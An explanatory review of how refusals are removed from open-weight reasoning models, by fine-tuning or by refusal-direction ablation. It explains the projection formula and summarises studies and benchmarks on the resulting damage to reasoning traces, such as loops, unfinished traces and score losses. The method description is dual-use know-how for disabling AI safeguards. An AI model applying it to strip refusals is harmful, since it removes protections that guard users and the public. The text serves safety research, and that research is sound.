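# Degradation of reasoning traces after uncensoring reasoning models

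## How reasoning models refuse, and how refusals are removed

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and other developers have released such models with open weights, so anyone can download and change the numbers that make up the model. These models refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. Uncensoring a model means changing it so that it stops refusing. People who do this usually want to leave the rest of the model's behavior intact, but the change often damages the written reasoning, which may repeat itself or break off, and the model may solve fewer problems than before.

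### The reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The model generates the trace the same way it generates the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each new token depending on all the tokens before it. Only markers separate the trace from the answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 put the trace between an opening and a closing thinking tag. The gpt-oss models instead use named channels, "analysis" for the trace and "final" for the answer (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Qwen3 models are hybrid thinking models, which can answer with or without a trace.

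The model has to produce the marker that closes the trace. Whoever runs the model sets a token budget, the maximum number of tokens it may write. If the budget runs out before the trace ends, the user gets no answer, however good the reasoning was.

### How models learn to reason

One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In the simplest form, described in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct solution earns one and any other earns zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained with one reward for correct answers and another for placing the reasoning inside the thinking tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces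 grew much longer, but they also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. They also trained R1 for safety, using a reward model that scored the trace as well as the answer.

Distillation takes less compute and trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, including its traces. DeepSeek made its distilled models from about 800,000 samples of R1's output, with no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training of their own. These models presumably learned much of how they respond to harmful requests by copying R1. Qwen3-8B likewise learned its reasoning from a much larger Qwen3 model.

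OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how a model can also learn to reason about its maker's rules. The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and give it the relevant safety policy along with each request, so that its traces cite the policy. They then delete the policy text from the examples and fine-tune the model on what remains, which teaches it to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that is given the policies. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss model this way, and when gpt-oss-20b refuses, its trace typically includes the rule that the request would break. OpenAI also says it put no direct optimization pressure on the two models' traces, so that outsiders could monitor those traces. Presumably this refers to the reinforcement learning stage, since the fine-tuning stage does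 train on traces.

These differences in training matter for uncensoring. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b extensively to reason about whether to comply, in the same trace where it solves problems. In a distilled model, such reasoning may be closer to a learned pattern of wording.

### Where the refusal happens

An ordinary chat model doesn't reason before it answers, so whether it refuses or complies has to be settled where the prompt ends and the response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much depends on the first few words of the response. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. They also compared safety-trained models with their base versions using KL divergence, which measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ.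 The difference was largest over the first few tokens and shrank quickly after that.

Whether a reasoning model refuses can be determined at the end of the prompt, somewhere in the trace, or at the step from trace to answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, investigated these possibilities in four models (two distilled DeepSeek models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b). They generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers from each trace. In all four models, the answers varied much less once the trace was fixed, which means the prompt alone did not settle the outcome. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was almost fully determined by the end of the trace.

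They next took prompts on which different traces led to opposite outcomes, cut the traces off after each sentence, and let the model continue. In the distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often fixed the outcome, and opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistent refusal or consistent compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was settled gradually. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the contrast cannot be attributed to distillation alone.

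Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more skeptical about the trace's role. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Across four open-weight models, it ranked refusals above compliances 84% to 95% of the time. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the trace. Many traces swung between arguments for refusing and for complying, but 71% to 92% of those swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Turning thinking off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

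These findings conflict less than their headline claims suggest. Ri and colleagues tested traces a fifth of the way in, so a trace that settled whether to refuse in its first sentence, as the distilled DeepSeek model's often did, would look just as rigid as one whose outcome was settled beforehand. Yamaguchi and colleagues also did their sentence-by-sentence analysis on prompts chosen because the trace mattered to the outcome. How much is settled before the trace begins remains in dispute. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances) was 76% to 88%, which is high but leaves a fair number of cases open.

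Related research gives mixed evidence on whether models decide before they start writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could read a model's decision to call a tool from its activations, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they artificially changed the decision, the model often made up reasons for the new one in its trace. But recognizing danger and refusing may be separate events. In a small experiment with medical requests, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found signs of safety concern while the model was still reading. These signs appeared in 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse and in none of 20 harmless ones, but also in six harmful requests that it answered. The refusal itself mostly took shape only once the model began to write.

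There may therefore be no single place to intervene to remove refusals. Even if an intervention changes how the model reads the prompt, the model can still reason its way back to a refusal in the trace. Intervening throughout the trace also affects the tokens in which the model does mathematics.

### Two routes of uncensoring

The older way to remove refusals is to fine-tune a released model, training it further on examples of compliance. Qi and colleagues found that a very short run raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and that the first few tokens of the response changed most. In a chat model, that change explains nearly all of the effect. A reasoning model's first tokens belong to its trace, so training on examples without traces, or with traces in another model's style, could change how it reasons as well as making it comply.

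The other route involves no training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced it, and hobbyists call it abliteration; the plainer term is refusal ablation. While a language model works, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Average the arrows over requests that the model refuses, average them over requests that it answers, and subtract. The difference is the refusal direction. (Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, which for chat models that refuse nearly everything harmful comes to much the same thing.) Scale this direction to length one and call it r. Refusal ablation then replaces every activation x with

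x' = x − r(r·x)

The product r·x measures how far x points along r. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the part of x at right angles to r unchanged. An equivalent change to the weights makes the removal permanent, so the model can no longer produce activations with a component along r.

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, none of which wrote reasoning traces. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless ones. Side effects looked minor on most tests. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the science test ARC and the school mathematics test GSM8K changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all five of these models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.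 Some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse, so the drop may come from the intended change in behavior.

### An illustration of collateral damage

The projection leaves a useful feature intact only if that feature is perpendicular to r. A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what happens when it is not.

Let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0). Suppose the model also represents a feature unrelated to refusal, such as one that tracks an unfinished step in a calculation, along the unit vector q = (0.6, 0.8). When this feature is active with strength 5, the activation is x = 5q = (3, 4). Taking the dot product with q recovers its strength, q·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

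Since r·x = 3, ablating r gives x' = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4), and the feature's value becomes q·x' = 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The feature has lost 36% of its strength, although the ablation did not target it. The fraction lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, here 0.6² = 0.36. At a cosine of 0.1 the loss would be only 1%, and at a right angle it would be zero.

A real model has far more dimensions than this. The activations of gpt-oss-20b have 2,880, and two directions picked at random in such a space are almost at right angles. But features are not random, so their directions may not be. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that changing one direction can affect another at right angles to it, because later layers of the model mix the two.

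Reasoning models may be more vulnerable to this sort of damage because their traces are long. On AIME problems, gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on average. The edited model generates every token, using the earlier ones as input, so a distortion too small to spoil a short answer has thousands of chances to throw the trace off course. This mechanism is plausible, but none of the experiments described so far isolates it.

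### One direction or several

If models represented refusal along more than one direction, removing it would take a larger or less precise edit. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions in chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that different kinds of refusal have their own directions but share a substantial common part, and that removing this part suppresses refusals broadly.

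Refusals look even harder to remove from reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation made all four of their models comply more often, but less reliably than chat models, and that it noticeably reduced reasoning ability. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a worse result for gpt-oss-20b. One refusal direction turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers and another turned none. A third removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only because the output became incoherent. The two sets of results on gpt-oss-20b are hard to compare because the requests and scoring differed, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice* discarded incoherent output. That filter matters a great deal, because a test that only checks for the absence of a refusal would have counted the incoherent text as a success.

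### Why people do it, and what they report

Much of the demand for uncensored models comes from over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On 2,885 benign test prompts, Ri and colleagues measured refusal rates from 6.0% for unmodified Qwen3-8B to 44.9% for unmodified gpt-oss-20b. Such tests tend to favor prompts that sound worse than they are, so everyday rates are probably lower. Other people object to political censorship, which was the reason for R1 1776, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1.

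Some people remove refusals because they want the harmful answers. OpenAI warned of this when it released gpt-oss, since a company cannot withdraw open weights once they are out. Safety researchers also need uncensored models, to learn what an attacker could get. OpenAI made its own unreleased versions of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, then trained them further in biology and cybersecurity. It says its training system preserves a model's reasoning behavior. Many of the modified models in circulation come from hobbyists, few of whom have a comparable system.

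Reports on uncensored reasoning models describe five kinds of failure. The trace may repeat itself until the token budget runs out, be cut off or missing, or change language midway. Benchmark scores may fall. The trace may also argue for refusal before an answer that complies, or the reverse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that refusal in a distilled model sits partly in the activations and partly in the written text, which could help explain this mismatch.

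None of these signs proves damage by itself. R1-Zero mixed languages before anyone had uncensored it. Yamaguchi and colleagues had to exclude the small fraction of traces from their unmodified models that did not finish within the token limit. Benchmark scores are the most ambiguous, because a test that counts a missing answer as wrong gives the same zero to a model that reasoned badly and to one that was reasoning well when it reached the token limit.

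## Four reasoning models tested before and after refusal ablation

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the same reasoning benchmarks on four models before and after refusal ablation, a comparison few people who uncensor models have made. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, they focused mainly on the Llama-based model and checked for side effects only by reading outputs. They added the benchmarks in the 2026 revision.

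### How much the trace decides

Before editing the models, the researchers measured how far the reasoning trace determines whether a model refuses. They used the test described earlier, with five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, which gave up to 25 answers for each prompt. They added 500 borderline prompts to their original 1,946 because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the originals that there was little variation to study.

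Another model graded each final answer without seeing the trace. It judged whether the answer was a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it was, with the last two rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These combine into a compliance score:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and a detailed, persuasive answer scores 1. A copy of gpt-oss-20b, one of the four models under study, graded every model before and after the edit. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the usual grader for this scale.

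The test compares the standard deviation of scores across all answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across answers that follow a single trace. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer after one scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the prompt but zero within each trace, so the choice of trace explains all the variation.

| Model | Average compliance score | Spread with the prompt fixed | Spread with the trace also fixed |
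|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models, cut it by 38% in Qwen3-8B and nearly eliminated it in gpt-oss-20b. The spread in gpt-oss-20b was already small because the model refused most prompts regardless of what its trace contained.

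Part of the fall comes from sample size. The spread for a prompt is calculated from up to 25 answers and the spread for a trace from only five, and small samples tend to understate spread, especially when one outcome is rare. If a model complies with a prompt one time in ten regardless of its trace, its expected spread is about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.17 over five, a fall of 38%. The average for Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence on its own.

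Individual prompts give better evidence. In all four models, some prompts had a spread near 0.5 overall but near zero within each trace, meaning that some traces consistently led to refusal and others to compliance. If each answer were a coin toss, all five answers to one trace would agree one time in 16, and this would happen in all five traces for only about one prompt in a million.

The contrast described earlier between early settling in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gradual settling in gpt-oss-20b comes from prompts like these. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the opening sentences that the Llama-based model had written, it usually ended the same way, perhaps because both models learned from R1. They did not run the sentence-by-sentence test on Qwen3-8B. The gradual pattern in gpt-oss-20b may be specific to the 32 prompts they sampled, since Ri and colleagues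 saw early settling in the same model on a broader set.

### Refusals and unfinished traces after the edit

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, a prompt direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and a trace direction from all the tokens of the reasoning trace. In either case, they removed the direction from every token the model processed, including those in the trace.

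Removing either the trace direction or the prompt direction made all four models refuse much less. The unmodified models refused between 29.8% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and 93.4% (gpt-oss-20b) of 487 held-out prompts. They refused 0.4% to 7.5% after ablation with the trace direction and 4.1% to 10.1% after ablation with the prompt direction.

These percentages overstate how complete the edit was. A prompt counted as refused only if its average score was below 0.4, so a model could hedge heavily, or answer only some of the time, and still count as compliant. The researchers also looked at 24 prompts that all four unmodified models always refused. On these prompts, the average score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. For Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, it was between 0.50 and 0.60 with either direction.

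A trace also scored zero if it was unfinished, meaning it reached the token limit before giving an answer. The share of unfinished generations on the same 24 prompts was as follows:

| Model | Unmodified | Prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 39.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
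| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Most of these changes are small, and in two cases the rate fell slightly. With at most 600 answers per model, one percentage point is about six answers. The exception is gpt-oss-20b with the prompt direction removed, whose rate rose from 2.4% to 39.9%. Some of its traces repeated themselves endlessly, and others turned into gibberish. The prompts and the token limit were the same before and after, so the edit caused nearly all of the increase.

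The damage is easy to miss in the compliance scores. After this edit, gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.56, close to the 0.52 it averaged after removal of the trace direction. But two-fifths of the generations never finished and scored zero, so the rest must have averaged about 0.94. The model either complied almost completely or produced no answer. When the trace direction was removed instead, nearly all the traces finished and the answers varied more in compliance.

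It is unclear why gpt-oss-20b broke down in this way. OpenAI trained it to reason about its rules before answering, so it might loop because it keeps considering whether to refuse but can no longer settle on a refusal. In that case, the loops should occur only on requests that lead it to consider refusing. Alternatively, the edit may have damaged something the model needs for writing any long text, in which case the loops should also appear on mathematics problems. All 24 prompts were harmful requests, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

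The researchers also chose each direction partly because removing it left the output coherent and complete. Removing a direction chosen less selectively would probably leave more traces unfinished than the table shows.

### Scores on reasoning benchmarks

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested each model's capabilities on three sets of harmless problems, before and after removing the trace direction. AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and BBEH Mini has 460 questions selected from a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

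The edited model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. The typical loss was 5% to 30% in relative terms, a much larger effect than Arditi and colleagues had seen on most tests of chat models.

A relative loss sounds larger than the same loss in percentage points. If a model solves 50% of the problems before the edit, a 5% relative loss is a drop of 2.5 percentage points, to 47.5%, and a 30% relative loss is a drop of 15 points, to 35%. On AIME, the first drop is less than one problem and the second is four or five.

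Differences of that size on AIME's 30 problems are hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers' error bars extend one standard error in each direction. With one attempt per problem, a score of 50% on AIME has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points if the scores are independent, so a 15-point fall would be only slightly larger than its standard error. On GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a 15-point fall would be clear, but a 2.5-point fall could easily be chance.

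The overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. If ablation made no difference and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of ten or more falls in twelve comparisons would be about 2%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons involve only four edited models, and one badly damaged model could account for three of the falls. Still, ablation probably reduced reasoning performance in at least some of the four. The unmodified models took the same tests, so the loss cannot have been there already.

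The result applies only to the trace direction. The benchmarks did not include the version of gpt-oss-20b that left 40% of its generations unfinished, so that version's losses on ordinary problems could be much larger.

### Does refusal share directions with reasoning?

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal and general capability are partly entangled, meaning that the model represents them along overlapping directions and removing one weakens the other, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The benchmark losses fit this explanation, but fit several others equally well.

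Alternatively, the measured direction may contain more than refusal. Traces that end in refusal tend to contain discussion of the law, ethics or the developer's policy, while traces that end in compliance tend to contain worked steps and checks of details, much like those for a mathematics problem. An average over every token of the trace will pick up this difference along with the refusal itself. Removing the resulting direction could then weaken problem-solving even if the model represents refusal and reasoning entirely separately.

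A small calculation shows why benchmark results cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose the true refusal direction r is at right angles to a direction s for reasoning style, and the averaging yields the estimate 0.8r + 0.6s. Removing this estimate takes away 0.6² = 36% of the strength of a feature along s, even though that feature has no overlap with refusal. It also leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the strength of a feature along r. An impure estimate therefore makes the edit both more damaging and less effective. Yamaguchi and colleagues observed both effects when they compared their reasoning models with chat models.

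This alternative has some support. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) argues that even the ordinary refusal direction, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, mixes refusal with formatting and with mathematical, coding and reasoning ability. It also argues that a cleaned direction avoids much of the damage. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) calls the evidence for such cleaning thin and notes that the relevant preprints cover only models of at most 14 billion parameters. If cleaning works, much of what looks like entanglement is an error in measuring the direction.

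Yamaguchi and colleagues also found generally low cosine similarity between the prompt direction and the trace direction of the same model. They take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models. That may be right, since removing either direction reduced refusals. But the similarity would also be low if both directions contained the same refusal component, each mixed with a large amount of something else, such as how the model reads a prompt in one case and how it writes a trace in the other. If the shared component has a length of 0.5 in each unit-length direction and the remainders are unrelated, the cosine similarity is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a comparable arrangement among different types of refusal.

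The experiment cannot rule out reasoning style as the cause of the losses. Rerunning the benchmarks with the prompt direction removed would have helped, because that direction comes from tokens the model reads before it writes any reasoning and so should contain less of the style of a trace. Similar losses from removing either direction would have supported entanglement.

Unfinished traces are another possible cause, since a model that reasons as well as before but takes longer can lose points at the token limit. With the trace direction removed, the share of unfinished generations on harmful prompts rose by only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, too little to explain a large loss if the increase was similar on the benchmarks. It may have been larger on competition mathematics, which usually requires much longer traces than a harmful request, so more of them are near the limit to start with.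 Yamaguchi and colleagues counted unfinished traces only on the harmful prompts, so this explanation also remains open. Measuring accuracy on only the problems that each model finished would largely settle it.

Experiments that alter the written trace without changing the model make both alternatives more plausible. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting noise into a trace can make it more than 200% longer as the model recovers, and that expressions of doubt are central to the recovery. Longer traces run out of tokens more often. Paraphrasing made traces shorter but reduced accuracy, so a change of wording alone can do harm. Doubt might also connect refusal and reasoning more directly, because a trace that leads to refusal is often full of hesitation, and a direction that captures hesitation could include part of what a model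 uses to catch its own mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Finally, the losses may have little to do with refusal. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that small changes to activations during reasoning can flip the final answer in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. Removing almost any direction might lower the scores of a model that sensitive. The usual check is to remove a random direction in the same way and compare the drop in scores, but Yamaguchi and colleagues do not report doing this.

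Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, did run this control on Qwen3-8B, though on a different kind of test. They used 1,000 MMLU questions and allowed only four tokens per answer, which leaves no room for a reasoning trace. The unmodified model scored 69.4%, the version without its refusal direction 70.1% and the version without a random direction 69.7%. These differences are no larger than chance would produce. Refusal ablation therefore need not harm Qwen3-8B's knowledge, or at least its ability to answer immediately. The test doesn't measure whether ablation harms long reasoning, or whether removing a random direction would do the same.

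Another of their experiments shows why the control matters. They supplied the opening words of a harmful response, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Unmodified Qwen3-8B claimed such responses as intended 22.1 percentage points less often than its ordinary ones. Refusal ablation eliminated this gap, but removing random directions also shrank it, to an average of 5.1 points over ten attempts, so most of the effect was not specific to refusal.

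Even a random direction is a weak control for the reasoning benchmarks. Activations have very little component along a random direction, so removing it barely changes them. A refusal direction is a difference between averages of real activations, so removing it probably changes them much more. A better control would remove a direction computed the same way from a contrast unrelated to refusal, such as traces about cooking and traces about travel, and matched for how much of the activation it removes. If reasoning scores fell just as far after that edit, the loss would be a general effect of altering the model's activations, not specific to refusal.

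## Benchmarks run with thinking switched off

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that uncensoring lowered scores on AIME and GPQA with thinking on. Reports that uncensoring does not reduce a model's ability usually rest on other tests, in which the model either picks among multiple-choice answers without writing anything or solves problems with thinking disabled. Many also give the KL divergence between the original and edited models at the first token of the response.

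### Multiple-choice tests without any writing

Testing programs often score multiple-choice benchmarks by likelihood. The program gives the model the question with each possible answer in turn and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. The model generates no text, so it can't loop, run out of tokens or change language.

Scores reported by the hobbyist DreamFast in *Gemma 4 E4B* suggest how much benchmarks miss when thinking is off. Gemma 4 E4B is a small reasoning model from Google. With likelihood scoring, the unmodified model got about 44% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 34% on GPQA Diamond. Google reports about 69% and 59% when the model writes out its reasoning. Other differences in setup may explain part of the 25-point gap on each benchmark, but most of it probably comes from thinking. An edit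 could in principle remove all the benefit of thinking without lowering either likelihood score.

With likelihood scoring, the larger reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B answered 84.44% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions correctly, and a widely downloaded version with its refusals ablated answered 83.78%. The difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it may be due to chance. On TruthfulQA, the same ablated version lost 5.75 points, and a second version, made with a more carefully chosen refusal direction, lost 5.02. Arditi and colleagues saw similar losses in chat models. Neither test required a reasoning trace, so the small change on MMLU doesn't show whether the edited model can still work through a long problem.

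### Chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four refusal ablation tools on sixteen models. Only three, all chat models, have benchmark scores from both before and after the edit: DeepSeek-7B (which predates DeepSeek-R1), Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. The sixteen also included two Qwen3 models that can write reasoning traces, but Young did not benchmark them.

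Young used MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Average scores across the three models fell by less than 0.8 points on both MMLU and HellaSwag with each of the three tools Young benchmarked. On GSM8K, the average fell by 0.13 and 0.28 points with two of the tools but by 7.81 with the third, which searches for its settings automatically. Most of that last drop comes from Yi-1.5-9B, whose score fell from 70.89% to 52.08%. This fall of 18.81 points is about ten times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

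Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. However, the other two tools changed Yi's score by only −0.38 and +1.51 points, which suggests that an edit can avoid any such overlap. Those tools may instead have preserved mathematical ability by removing less of the refusal. Young reports refusal rates only for the third tool, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

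GSM8K may have been the most sensitive of the three tests for a simpler reason. It was the only one on which the model had to write out its work, since MMLU and HellaSwag normally use likelihood scoring. Even in a few lines of arithmetic, an early mistake can make the final number wrong. If that is the reason, a trace of several thousand tokens should be even more fragile.

Formatting could also explain some of Yi's loss, because Young counted an answer only if it appeared in exactly the expected form. Such strict matching can make a large difference. One fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 E4B scored 60.4% on GSM8K under strict matching, but 81.0% when DreamFast accepted the last number in the response as the answer. The unmodified model scored 87.0% and 88.0% respectively, so strict matching made the loss look about four times as large.

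### Newer models with thinking disabled

Young's later study, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, covers larger and more recent models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. It compares five pairs of older and newer releases, with four or five kinds of edit per model and 42 main edited versions in total. Newer releases were not always harder to uncensor. Many edits left much of the refusal in place, which may be one reason they did so little damage.

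Young scored every original and edited model on the same five tests: MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions), GSM8K (500), the instruction-following test IFEval (541), and two programming tests, HumanEval (164) and MBPP (500). All runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and all had thinking disabled. Qwen3.8-27B normally begins with a reasoning trace, so its prompt included an empty, closed trace. The models could still write out steps in their answers, which were limited to 512 tokens on GSM8K and 2,048 on MMLU-Pro.

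The scores of the two newest large models, with the range across four edited versions of each, were as follows:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B, original | Edited versions | Gemma 4 31B, original | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 79.6% | 78.5–79.6% | 85.6% | 85.2–86.1% |
| GSM8K | 96.2% | 95.8–97.0% | 96.6% | 96.4–97.0% |
| IFEval | 80.6% | 79.5–82.4% | 91.5% | 89.6–91.7% |
| HumanEval | 97.6% | 93.9–97.0% | 92.7% | 86.0–90.9% |
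| MBPP | 80.8% | 79.2–80.6% | 71.4% | 63.0–70.0% |

Scores on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K barely changed. GSM8K is a weak test here because the models solve about 96% of its problems with short answers and no reasoning trace. On the programming tests, every edited version of both models scored below its original. But all four versions of a model are compared with the same original score, so if the original scored slightly high by chance, all four would look damaged. All four edited versions of another model, Olmo-3.1-32B, scored higher than their original on HumanEval.

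Across the 42 edited versions, the average change over the five tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. The worst case was a version of OLMo-2-32B that lost 13.2 points on MBPP. Differences of one or two points on a single test are within measurement noise. Most of these edits did little harm to direct answers, but Young notes that the study does not measure ability in reasoning mode.

### What first-token KL divergence measures

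If P(i) is the probability that the original model gives to token i as the next token, and Q(i) is the edited model's, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original is evenly split between two opening words, and the edited model favors one of them by 71% to 29%. The divergence is then about 0.1.

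People who uncensor models usually calculate this divergence for only the first token of the response and average it over 100 harmless prompts. In the 2025 comparison, Young treated values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1.0 as a significant shift. The study's GSM8K scores fit this scale badly. With the tool that searches for its settings, DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence of the three benchmarked models, 0.043, but lost 4.5 points. Mistral-7B had the highest, 0.317, and lost 0.15 points. Yi-1.5-9B lost 18.81 points at a divergence of 0.248.

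The later study gives stronger evidence. Young selected every edited model under a cap of 0.1 on first-token divergence, yet the two largest losses occurred within that cap. Both came from an additional edit that Young adapted to certain models' architectures. In Gemma 4 31B, this edit had a first-token divergence of about 0.06 but cut the HumanEval score by 53.0 points, from 92.7% to 39.7%, and the MBPP score by 33.6 points. The average over all five tests fell by 21.4 points, which implies that GSM8K changed by less than one point. Checking only GSM8K and first-token divergence would therefore have missed the damage. In OLMo-2-32B, the same kind of edit lowered the average by 8.1 points at a divergence of about 0.085.

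Across 56 edited models, the rank correlation between first-token divergence and change in ability was effectively zero (−0.03). This may partly be because the cap kept all 56 divergence values in a narrow range. A very high divergence is still a warning. One heavily modified version of Gemma 4 E4B had a divergence of 1.10 and lost 20.9 points on GSM8K in DreamFast's tests. A low divergence is much weaker evidence that a model kept its ability.

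Young also measured divergence over whole answers. The method takes an answer y written by the original model and checks, token by token, how much less probable the edited model makes it:

(1/n) Σ [log P(yₜ) − log Q(yₜ)]

Here n is the number of tokens, and both models see the same preceding text at each step. Young calculated this on the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts. The measure tracked losses in ability better, with a correlation of −0.48. Two edits of Gemma 4 31B with similar first-token values, 0.069 and 0.085, differed about fortyfold on it, at 0.007 and 0.279. But even this version misses loops, because the edited model always continues from the original's text. Its own mistakes never enter its input, so repetition can't build up.

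The first-token measure shows the same weakness in tests with thinking on. DreamFast ran GSM8K on Gemma 4 E4B and 23 modified versions in thinking mode. Most versions made by refusal ablation alone scored about as well as the original or slightly better, so editing a model does not necessarily harm short mathematical reasoning. Two versions with further fine-tuning did much worse, scoring 60.4% and 69.8% under strict matching, although their first-token divergences were only 0.05 and 0.07. On 400 harmful requests, also in thinking mode, the first hit the token limit 90 times and the second 45 times, while the original never did. For a larger model in the same family, *Gemma 4 12B Unified* reports a 19.6% loop rate in one edited version with a divergence of 0.242, while another with a slightly higher divergence, 0.282, left only 6.9% of its answers empty.

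The first token may also be the wrong place to measure a reasoning model. When the tool in Young's later study edited Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, it closed the trace before measuring, so the first token belonged to the answer. The measurement therefore skipped the trace, where such a model does most of its reasoning.

### How rare errors accumulate

A simple calculation shows how much the length of a trace matters. Suppose that every token an edited model writes has a 0.00005 chance of derailing the text, for instance by starting a loop. The chance that a text of n tokens derails somewhere is

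1 − (1 − 0.00005)ⁿ

This is 1% for a 200-token answer, 22% for a 5,000-token trace, and 63% for the 20,000 tokens that gpt-oss-20b writes on a typical AIME problem.

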